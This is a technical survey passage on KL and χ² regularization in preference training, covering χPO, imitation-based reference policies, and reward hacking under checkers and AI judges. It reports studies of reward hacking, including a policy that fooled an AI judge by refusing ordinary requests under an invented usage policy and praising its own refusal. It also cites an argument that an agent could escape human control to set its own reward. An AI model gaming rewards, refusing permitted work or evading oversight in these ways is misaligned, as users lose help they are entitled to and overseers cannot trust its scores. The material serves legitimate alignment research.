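Because DPO trains a language model on a fixed set of comparisons, Huang, Zhan and colleagues treated it as a problem in offline reinforcement learning in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2025). Their dataset holds n comparisons between pairs of responses sampled from the reference policy. They asked whether overoptimization is unavoidable with such data or a better algorithm could prevent it. In response, they proposed a new algorithm, χPO, which replaces the logarithm in DPO's objective with another function and in effect adds a χ² penalty.

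### Pessimism and coverage

Offline theory's main remedy for unreliable estimates is pessimism, which values each policy by the worst case that the data allow. Suppose two reward functions explain the recorded comparisons equally well. Both give response A a reward of 0.5. The first gives B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, while the second gives B 0 and C 1. Always giving B could earn 1 or 0, so its pessimistic value is 0. Always giving A guarantees 0.5, and no policy guarantees more. An algorithm that maximizes whichever function it fits will choose B or C and may earn nothing.

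How much the data can guarantee about a policy depends on its coverage coefficient,

C(π) = average of π(y)/π₀(y) under π,

which equals one plus the χ² divergence. For a policy that always gives the same response, it is one divided by that response's reference probability. In the chatbot with three responses, the coefficient is 1 for the reference policy, 11 for always giving the good response and 1,000 for always giving the exploiting one.

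Some algorithms have a guarantee called single-policy concentrability, which means that the number of comparisons they need to match a given policy, to within some error, grows with that policy's own coverage coefficient. Other algorithms need all-policy concentrability, so the number grows with the largest coefficient among all the policies that training could choose. To match a policy that always gives the good response, the relevant coefficient is 11 under the first guarantee and 1,000 under the second, because the second also counts policies that give a response nobody wants. The first guarantee also applies when the given policy is the reference policy, so with enough data the trained policy cannot end up much worse than the reference.

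Even a single policy's coefficient can be large for long responses, because the theory treats each whole response as a single outcome. If the average density ratio is 1.05 at every token, regardless of the preceding tokens, the coefficient for a 200-token response is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

### A counterexample to the KL penalty

Huang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is too weak to give single-policy concentrability. Their simplest example has four responses, A, B, C and D, where D has a reward of 0. The reference policy gives A with probability 1/2, B and C with probability 1/(2n) each, and D otherwise. The true reward function is the one that favors B.

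With n = 100, the dataset contains 200 sampled responses, each with a 1% chance of being B or C. There is a 13% chance that neither appears. The data then cannot distinguish the two reward functions, and the fitted one may favor C. The table shows what happens if it does. The last row uses χPO's penalty, which combines χ² and KL.

| Policy | A | C | B or D | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 0.26 |
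| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.3% | 0.20 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.22 | 83% | 8% | 8% | 0.42 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 72% | 2% | 26% | 0.36 |
| Mixed penalty, β = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 4% | 0.47 |

Always giving A would earn 0.5. With a small β, the KL-penalized policy exploits the error on C, and with a large β it keeps giving D, which the data show to be bad.

A well-tuned KL penalty still works on this example. At the best β, the loss relative to always giving A is about 1/(√n + 2), which shrinks about as fast as the theory requires. But the appendix has a stronger version with a second prompt, where A earns a small reward and everything else earns nothing. Learning that small advantage requires a small β, which leads the policy to exploit C on the first prompt. The researchers set the small reward to log 2/(2 log n) and proved that, with probability at least 6%, the loss at every β is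 at least a constant divided by log n.

For n = 10,000, the lowest possible average loss across the two prompts is about 0.013 with the KL penalty and 0.0013 with the mixed penalty. Getting the loss below 0.001 with the KL penalty would take more than 10²⁷ comparisons. However, the small reward changes with n, so the result describes the worst case for each dataset size. On any fixed problem, the loss with the KL penalty can fall faster as n grows.

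DPO is known to often make both preferred and rejected responses less likely, and the example reproduces this. Only A and D occur in the data, yet at β = 0.1 the KL penalty lowers the probability of both and moves that probability to C, which no annotator has seen.

### From DPO to χPO

For each recorded comparison, let z₊ be the density ratio of the preferred response and z₋ that of the rejected one. DPO chooses the policy that maximizes the sum, over all comparisons, of

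log σ(β · [log z₊ − log z₋]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

χPO replaces the logarithm of each ratio with the function

φ(z) = z + log z.

χPO also clips the reward difference to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible true reward. If a policy has made the preferred response three times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the reward difference under DPO is β · log 6, or 1.79β. Under χPO it is 1.79β + 2.5β = 4.29β, so a smaller change in the policy can express the same preference.

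The new function comes from a different penalty. Suppose that a penalty is β times the average of f(z) under the reference policy, for some convex function f. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best policy satisfies

r(y) = β · f′(z(y)) + constant,

as long as no probability is zero. The KL penalty has f(z) = z log z, whose derivative is log z plus a constant, and this gives DPO. The function f(z) = ½(z − 1)² gives half the χ² divergence, with derivative z − 1. But a pure χ² penalty can push a response's probability to exactly zero, where the equation fails and nobody can read a reward off the policy. Adding the KL penalty prevents this, because log z falls without limit as z approaches zero. The combined penalty is

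β · (½χ² + KL),

and its derivative is φ(z). The weight on KL can be any positive number up to 1 without weakening the main guarantee by more than a constant factor. KL is there only to make the DPO-style formula valid, while χ² supplies the pessimism.

The effect on the density ratio is large. The table compares responses by how much their reward exceeds that of a response whose probability doesn't change.

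| Reward advantage | KL penalty | Mixed penalty (χPO) | χ² part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1β | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 5β | 148 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 10β | 22,026 | 8.8 | 11 |

The ratio grows exponentially with the advantage under KL but only about linearly under the mixed penalty, where it is therefore at most roughly 1 + R/β.

With a KL penalty and β = 0.5, the chatbot with three responses gave the exploiting response 65% of the time. The mixed penalty with the same β reduces this to 0.7%. At its best β, about 0.06, the mixed penalty achieves a true reward of 0.63, compared with a true reward of 0.105 for the KL penalty at its best β. As with KL, a much smaller β still leads to exploitation.

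### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a true reward between 0 and R. The set of policies Π available to training must contain the best policy under the mixed penalty, and no policy in Π may imply a reward difference above some limit L. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, χPO's policy falls short of any comparison policy π* by at most a constant times

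sqrt(C(π*) · E) + β · C(π*) + E/β, where E = L² · exp(4R) · log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Setting β = sqrt(E/C(π*)) makes all three terms equal. The number of comparisons needed for a loss of ε is then proportional to C(π*)/ε² and does not depend on the coverage of other policies.

The proof treats χPO as fitting a reward model and then optimizing against it. The fitted model is accurate on the reference policy's output, with a mean squared error of about E. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error under another policy π is then at most about sqrt(C(π) · E). The trained policy's own coefficient could be enormous, which is what ruins the guarantee for DPO. But the penalty subtracts about β · C(π), and the difference

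sqrt(C · E) − β · C

can never exceed E/(4β), however large C is. A KL penalty grows too slowly to cancel the error in this way.

The theorem is more useful for comparing algorithms than for estimating how much data to collect. At R = 5, exp(4R) is about 485 million. The researchers consider an exponential dependence on R intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, in which comparisons between very unequal responses nearly always turn out the same way and so show little about how much better one response is. If we count every setting of the weights, log|Π| is also huge, about 11 billion for a model with a billion 16-bit parameters.

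The best β depends on C(π*), which a designer rarely knows. If the designer chooses β without knowing C(π*), the loss grows in proportion to C(π*) instead of its square root. Huang and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can achieve single-policy concentrability if preferences may be arbitrary, as when annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For that case, they give an iterative version of χPO that needs stronger coverage.

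### The summarization experiment

The researchers compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts. Both algorithms started from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model already trained on summaries and used about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o then judged the trained models' summaries against those in the original dataset for 512 posts. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three random seeds.

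| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

In the first row, a standard setup for DPO, the two algorithms did about equally well. χPO degraded less than DPO with long training and a small β, though it also got worse after four passes at β = 0.05. The same β is a stronger penalty in χPO, and χPO's policies also stayed closer to the reference in KL. A larger β for DPO might therefore close part of the gap, but the table has no results that test this.

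The experiment also departed from the algorithm in the theorem. Density ratios made training unstable, so the researchers replaced φ(z) with z^α + γ · log z, clipped extreme values and searched over α and γ for χPO. DPO had no equivalent settings. Judging from the settings they list, only the run with β = 0.05 and two passes appears to have used α = 1, which corresponds to χ². The other five apparently used α = 1/4, a weaker penalty. At a reward advantage of 10β, that penalty allows a density ratio of about 500 with γ = 1 and about 10,000 with γ = 0.1, compared with 8.8 for χPO as published. The researchers say such penalties have similar guarantees but need more data. The results support penalties stronger than KL more clearly than they support χ² itself.

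### Data from other models

χPO's guarantee requires the responses in the dataset to come from the reference policy, but developers often train on responses written by other models. The density ratio then no longer indicates how well the dataset covers a response. A response may be common under the reference policy but absent from the dataset, and χPO would barely penalize it.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. The paper's own method, PEPO, trains two or more DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data. It then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns it, after an adjustment for scale, so an exploit that only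 one policy has learned remains unlikely.

On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, PEPO's win rate against the initial model was 76.1% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with an added imitation term. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Standard errors were between 1.2 and 1.6 points. Each figure comes from the method's best epoch, so the results measure peak quality and give little evidence of how fast each method deteriorates afterwards. χPO still clearly beat the imitation variant on Mistral, even without its guarantee.

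PEPO's guarantee covers only problems with finitely many prompts and responses, each treated separately. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can handle both general policy classes and an unknown data source. Another extension, *SquareχPO* (2025), adapts χPO to preference labels altered by noise or privacy protection.

### KL with explicit pessimism

A KL penalty can also give single-policy guarantees if the algorithm adds pessimism separately. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, subtract an uncertainty term from the estimated reward before computing the exponential tilt. When each response's reward is estimated separately, this term is inversely proportional to the square root of the response's reference probability. In the four-response example with n = 100, the term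 is ten times as large for C as for A.

They proved that the data needed for an error of ε then grows only as 1/ε, with a factor that depends on how well the data covers the best policy. For penalties with a strongly convex f, such as χ², they obtained the same rate without pessimism or any coverage condition. In both results, success is measured by reward minus the penalty, which is an easier target than the true reward alone. The results do not contradict the counterexample, which concerns true reward and a KL penalty without added pessimism. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a similar result for forward KL.

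Huang and colleagues consider it infeasible to compute the uncertainty term faithfully for a large language model. χPO is attractive mainly because it needs only the two models' probabilities.

### Choosing among sampled answers

χ² regularization can also work without any training, as an alternative to best-of-n sampling. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, sample from the best policy under a χ² penalty,

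π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Their algorithm draws n responses, finds the λ at which the last factor averages 1 over the sample, and then accepts or rejects responses at random in proportion to that factor. If four responses score 0, 1, 1 and 4 and β is 3, λ is −1.5. The top response then has a 46% chance of being chosen, whereas best-of-four would always choose it.

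Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's output. No method can guarantee a loss below a quarter of ε · sqrt(C(π*)), and the χ² method matches this limit up to a constant when β is well chosen. Even with the ideal n, the loss of best-of-n may shrink only in proportion to ε^(2/3), so making the reward model 1,000 times more accurate would reduce the loss by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000. The χ² method needs roughly R/β samples, while sampling from a KL-penalized policy in the same way can take exp(R/β).

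The experiments used questions from mathematics and science benchmarks. When Phi-3-Mini wrote up to 8,192 answers per question and the weakest of four reward models scored them, best-of-n lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6%, while the χ² method raised it by 0.9%. Across three benchmarks and four reward models, the χ² method had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also chose the best β for their method but fixed n for best-of-n, which could have done better with fewer samples. They suspect that grading answers only as right or wrong favors best-of-n, because the best policy then spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers, and a well-chosen n is already close to optimal.

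## When the reference policy is itself a learned imitation

A limit on divergence from a reference policy protects the true reward only if behavior close to that policy is acceptable. For a language model, the reference policy is usually a network trained to predict what people write. Developers may trust those people, but the network also gives some probability to things they would never do. Offline reinforcement learning has a similar problem when it must estimate the behavior policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable optimizer could exploit the difference between the network and the people it imitates, even under a fairly tight KL limit. Their argument uses rewards between 0 and 1, so it does not depend on heavy-tailed errors.

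### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Cohen and colleagues use a coin example to show that a policy can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the trusted policy it imitates. Suppose the trusted policy always shows tails, and the imitator shows heads 1% of the time. The divergence KL(trusted‖imitator) is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator is nearly perfect by this measure. If the trained policy copies the imitator exactly, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the trusted policy is infinite, because it sometimes shows heads and the trusted policy never does.

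The problem remains when the trusted policy's probability of heads is tiny rather than exactly zero, although the divergence is then finite. If the trusted policy shows heads once in a million times, a policy that always shows heads is 4.6 nats from the imitator and 13.8 nats from the trusted policy. A cap of 5 nats on divergence from the imitator would allow that policy.

Training an imitator raises the probability of recorded actions, which reduces KL(trusted‖imitator). This divergence barely penalizes a little extra probability on actions missing from the record. When the imitator then serves as the reference policy, the KL penalty limits KL(trained‖imitator). But KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so keeping both divergences small does not limit KL(trained‖trusted). *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies learners that aim for a small KL(imitator‖teacher) instead.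 This is hard with human teachers, because a record shows what they did but not how likely they were to do anything else.

An imitator that only acts on its own predictions will rarely show these extra behaviors. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitation would probably not cause human extinction. Optimization is more worrying because it can make a rare behavior common.

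### A one-time cost for switching behavior

Suppose an imitator assigns 99.9% probability to the teacher leaving 1% of replies empty, at random, and 0.1% to the teacher leaving every reply empty in the current situation. If a trained policy gives only empty replies, the first adds 4.5 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator. That reply also raises the probability of the always-silent teacher to 9%, so the second adds only 2.3 nats. The third adds 0.09 nats, and all later ones together add about 0.001. The total never exceeds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the conversation lasts. If the imitator had assigned zero probability to the always-silent teacher from the start, 20 empty replies would have added 92 nats.

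Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues generalizes this to an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. The imitator takes a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could describe the demonstrators' behavior. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(-n), so each extra bit halves the weight. The imitator then updates the weights according to how well each program predicted the recorded actions.

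Now suppose something happens for the first time. For every program that fits the record, there is a longer one that makes the same predictions until this event and then searches for actions with high reward. Both programs have predicted the record equally well, so the data cannot have changed their relative weight. If the extra code is Δ bits long, the longer program still has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the shorter one. Adding up all such pairs, the imitator gives at least 2^(−Δ) of its total weight to the reward-seeking behavior. A policy that switches to this behavior therefore has a density ratio of at most 2^Δ, which gives

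KL(trained‖imitator) ≤ Δ · log 2.

The paper states the limit as Δ/log 2, about twice the figure its proof gives. The extra code has to recognize the event, compute the reward, specify how much reward is enough and carry out the search. None of these parts grows with the number of actions after the switch. The policy uses none of its KL budget while it imitates the reference policy, so it can do that until a suitable event occurs.

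Cohen and colleagues describe the code for the search as small but do not give its length. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the switch would require 693 nats, far more than the 6 or 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for a whole response. But a continuously running agent allowed 0.01 nats per action would accumulate that much in about 70,000 actions. The theorem is therefore more worrying for long-running agents than for chatbots that start afresh with each prompt.

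The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal proxy reward exists within the budget. Training might not find that policy, and the policy is harmful only if nearly maximal proxy reward requires bad behavior. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could secure high reward permanently by escaping human control and setting its own reward signal.

### More data and other distances

The KL penalty for switching rises very slowly with more training data. The amount of data does not appear in the bound, so more data helps only by covering more simple events. Once the data include an event, the imitator has been trained on how people respond to it, and the optimizer has to wait for a different one that may take more code to describe.

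Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even log log t, where t is the number of steps so far, eventually grows faster. The proof treats the arrival of a particular time step as an event. For example, after a billion steps, step 10^100 is still in the future, and it takes only a few characters to write down. No real agent will run that long, so we can infer little from this proof about the events available to an agent in practice. The researchers' practical argument is more persuasive. Developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets, yet their cars still meet unprecedented road conditions.

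Replacing KL with total variation distance would make matters worse. Under a 1% cap on total variation, an optimizer can move one percentage point of probability from other actions to the action with the highest expected reward, even if the reference policy never takes that action. A finite KL limit would at least rule out actions that the reference policy never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that only reward-maximizing actions become more likely under a total variation cap, even when the reference policy is the trusted policy itself.

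A χ² penalty would penalize the switch much more heavily. In the silent teacher example, the density ratio approaches 1,000, so the χ² divergence approaches 999. But the divergence still measures distance from the imitator, and it does not correct the imitator's mistakes about people.

### The Mixtral experiment

Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether simple but unhuman behavior also incurs only a small KL penalty when the reference is an ordinary language model. They set up conversations between a teacher and a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's replies. The teacher was a policy that adjusted Mixtral's token probabilities, with unmodified Mixtral as its reference. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this score as its reward. An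 episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

The researchers first tried PPO with a fixed penalty per token. Once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. They therefore built a hard cap into the policy. At each token, the network output the fraction of its remaining KL budget to use and mixed its own probabilities with Mixtral's accordingly. The log density ratio of the chosen token was then subtracted from the budget. The total budget for an episode was 10 or 20 nats.

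With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. This raised the total reward because silent exchanges are short, so more of them fit into an episode. For example, if an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and scores 0.9, six of them fit into 240 tokens and score 5.4 in total. If a silent exchange takes 8 tokens, 30 of them fit and score 15. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. It used much of its budget on the first few replies, and staying silent after that used little more. With 10 nats, the teacher used almost its whole budget on the same strategy but only partly succeeded.

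GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first policy in each pair won, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3 ± 3.6% | 4.0 ± 2.2% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3 ± 4.1% | 29.0 ± 5.1% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7 ± 4.3% | 14.3 ± 4.0% |

The intervals are about as wide as 300 comparisons would give, so they seem to reflect the choice of transcripts and not differences between training runs. Only three runs had a budget of 20 nats, and four had a budget of 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it makes sense for studying what a successful optimizer does, but training did not reliably find a high-reward strategy at that budget. The judge was a weak model by current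 standards, although it is easy to tell that a silent teacher is worse than one who answers.

The experiment also gives indirect evidence of a gap between Mixtral and the people it imitates. A behavior with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference policy has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under that policy. Cohen and colleagues could not measure how often human teachers repeatedly say nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you," but they doubt it happens in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the trained policy is more than 10 nats from human behavior.

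They acknowledge that the experiment tests only part of their theory. It supports the claim that an optimizer can redirect an imitator to a simple behavior with only a small KL penalty. It doesn't test whether reward-seeking incurs a small penalty because a short program can search for high reward, since the behavior in the experiment, silence, is simple for other reasons. They considered the base model and the training too weak to test this directly.

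### Total divergence and the average per token

A policy with a KL budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens can use most of it at a few important points, even though the average is less than 0.08 nats per token.

Cohen and colleagues retrained the teacher on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budget, which halved the average budget per token. Even so, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a total budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

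It is therefore better to limit the total KL divergence over an episode than the average per token, because a limit on the average allows a larger total as episodes grow longer. At 0.08 nats per token, a conversation of 5,000 tokens would be allowed 400 nats, or 577 bits, which is enough for a switch in behavior that takes that many bits to describe.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) found similarly concentrated changes in language models that had learned from automatically checked answers. The training recipe DAPO left the probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of token positions, and another recipe, SimpleRL, did so at more than 98%. The changes at the remaining positions were not necessarily harmful, but averaging over all positions would make them look small.

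### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator as the reference policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α = 0.1 and the weights are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, it keeps the top two models.

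The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator chooses A 60% of the time and B 10% of the time. In the remaining 30% of cases, it defers to the demonstrator.

As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Every density ratio is then at least as large when measured against the imitator, so

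KL(trained‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(trained‖demonstrator).

A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the trusted people, and it never does anything they would never do. If the true model has prior weight w, the probability that it is never discarded is at least 1 − α/w. When the models disagree too much, there may be no policy within the budget, so the optimizer must be able to decline to act and let a person decide.

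This guarantee requires the imitator to have the true model among its candidates, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many realistic settings. It also requires a good choice of α, which depends on the unknown w.

### The cost of asking

The imitator asks less often over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities, over all future steps, is at most

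|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. They also simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, with 531,441 candidate models of the agent's choices. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked about 487 times and no client left. If all the candidates start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this simulation is about 10^50. The theorem therefore proves that asking eventually becomes rare but gives no useful estimate of how soon.

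Paul Christiano raised a concern about how many questions the imitator must ask in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Michael Cohen's online announcement of the result. In Christiano's example, only one of N candidate models is correct. At each of N decisions, at least one wrong model disagrees with the correct one, and the imitator has to ask every time because it cannot tell which disagreement is dangerous. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/w, which could be astronomically large.

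Cohen replied that early observations would rule out many wrong models at once, so the number of questions would at first grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. After that, the number depends on how much prior weight the harmful models have compared with the correct one. Cohen expected the correct model to be simpler, because a harmful model must both predict the demonstrator accurately and compute when to deviate. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than the programs it generates and runs, and thought there was a significant chance that harmful models outweigh the correct one by a factor of 2^100 or more. Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule for asking less often, but the number of questions still grows with this ratio.

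*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, in the worst case, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense, both the rate of asking and the average loss can go to zero. The paper avoids Bayesian inference by assuming that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Applying this assumption requires a useful measure of similarity between situations.

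### Approximations and alternatives

Cohen and colleagues could not test the cautious imitator because computing it exactly is infeasible for a large language model. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but where a catastrophe is possible, they would not rely on an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the plausible models. PEPO, the method of Barla and colleagues, also starts from the lowest probability, but it then rescales the results to sum to one. Rescaling can raise some of them above the demonstrator's probabilities, which breaks the inequality that the guarantee needs.

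*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a practical algorithm based on a similar idea. It draws an output from one of several models at random and is more likely to accept it if even the lowest probabilities the models assign to it are reasonably high. After R rejected outputs, it gives no answer. If s of the models are safe, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times their average risk. With R = 10 and two safe models that each have a risk of 0.001%, the limit is 0.01%, whatever the other models do. The algorithm works without identifying which models are safe, but it often gives no answer if the safe ones rarely produce similar outputs, which may be the case even for harmless language models.

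Keeping an AI's behavior close to what people would do can also prevent useful behavior. In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* by Cohen and colleagues, one reader argued that a person might sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria even if the cure required steps that the person would never take. The researchers accept that their approach could limit superhuman performance.

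*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent with no such limit on how far its behavior may depart from that of people. It maximizes expected reward nearly all the time. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a large loss. After a long run of good rewards, an unfamiliar situation offers little possible gain and a risk of that loss, so the agent avoids it. If its expected value falls below −1, a trusted mentor takes over. The agent also lets mentors act at random times, less and less often, to learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor, and that its own optimization never triggers a sufficiently simple new kind of event before a mentor has done so. Like Theorem 1, their proof assumes an idealized Bayesian learner that no computer can run exactly.

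## Dropping, moving or replacing the penalty in recent training

Many language models now learn from rewards that involve no human judgment. A program compares the model's final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests. For tasks without a checkable answer, another language model often scores each response.

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks that are checked by rules. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, name GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples, and say that the developers of Kimi K2 kept the penalty to stabilize training. The researchers write that developers drop the penalty because it slows training and may not improve the result, and because they want the policy to move further from the starting model than the penalty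 would allow. The usual argument for staying near the reference policy is also weaker for these tasks, since a program that compares two numbers is about as reliable on unusual text as on ordinary text.

### A reward of zero or one

The exponential tilt gives another reason. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time, gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 5% of the time, and gives an answer that the checker rejects the rest of the time. Both kinds of accepted answer earn a reward of 1, so the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, exp(1/β). At β = 0.5, the model is correct 57% of the time and gives the accepted wrong answer 14% of the time. As β approaches zero, these figures approach 80% and 20%. Accuracy rises as the penalty weakens, while the ratio of correct answers to accepted wrong ones stays at 4 to 1. In the three-response chatbot example,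 by contrast, the reward model scored the exploiting response above the good one, so a weaker penalty shifted the odds toward the exploit.

Actual training only approximates the tilt. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied the difference with a transformer small enough (101,706 parameters) that they could compute the probability of every answer exactly. It answers 64 single-digit multiplication problems, choosing each answer from 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the checker accepts the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44% of the time, and an average of 12.8% of the probability it gave to the two accepted answers went to the wrong one. The tilt would leave this share unchanged.

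The researchers varied how many problems shared a wrong answer. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training without a penalty reduced the share of wrong answers to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share of wrong answers ended at 16.0%, with large differences between runs, and accuracy ended at 84.0%.

This is because all the problems share the network's weights. If the checker accepts "37" on one problem and rejects it on the other 63, the updates from those 63 make "37" less likely on every problem. If it accepts "37" on all 64, the updates from all of them make it more likely. Li and colleagues confirmed this by giving each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems sharing a wrong answer then had almost no effect.

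They then added a KL penalty when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem. Raising β to 0.3 returned the wrong share to its original level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. With a wrong share of about 12.8%, accuracy could not exceed 87%, even if the model gave only accepted answers. About two-thirds of the drop in accuracy therefore came from restoring wrong answers that training would have removed, and the rest came from answers the checker rejects.

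Li and colleagues say the penalty commits the model to its original mix of accepted answers, which is useful only if training would make that mix worse. Training did so at a learning rate three times higher, where a wrong answer that was accepted on every problem rose in share by 60 percentage points on average. Restoring its original share of 12.8% would have been a large improvement, but they tested the penalty only at the lower learning rate.

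The researchers also compared two ways of fixing the checker. One removed a wrong answer shared by all 64 problems, and the other removed 64 wrong answers that each worked on a single problem. Both fixes eliminated the same number of errors, but accuracy was 8 points higher after the first than after the second, and 38 points higher at the larger learning rate. The model is tiny and the researchers had trained the wrong answers into it, so these figures may not carry over to large language models.

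### A sweep of penalties against an AI judge

A learned judge gives graded scores and can score an exploit above a good response. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a KL penalty helps in this case. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores, then used them as judges to train other models. The 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold standard on a fixed test set was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

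That agreement did not last once a policy was trained against the judge. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B earned rising scores from the judge, while its scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. The researchers repeated the training with penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, with the same result each time. They had left the penalty out of their main experiments because it brought no improvement.

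The sweep does not show that stronger penalties would fail. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and standardizes their scores by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A coefficient of 0.1 therefore subtracts only about a tenth of a standard deviation per nat of KL divergence. At that coefficient, the exponential tilt would multiply a response's odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, for one additional standard deviation of score. A much larger coefficient would keep the policy near its starting point, though it might also prevent useful learning. The sweep also covered only one judge and one starting policy.

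Policies trained with judges that wrote out their reasoning before scoring also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the Llama policy earned its scores by refusing ordinary requests. It cited an invented usage policy that prohibited the request, marked the end of its response, and then added a note praising the refusal. This strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

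The gold scores alone would have made this look like a success. Liu and colleagues tested the KL penalty only with judges that did not reason, so we don't know whether it would have prevented the false refusals. A high KL divergence might at least have been a warning sign, because an instruction-following model would rarely respond to a request for an essay on good habits with such a refusal.

### Resetting the reference

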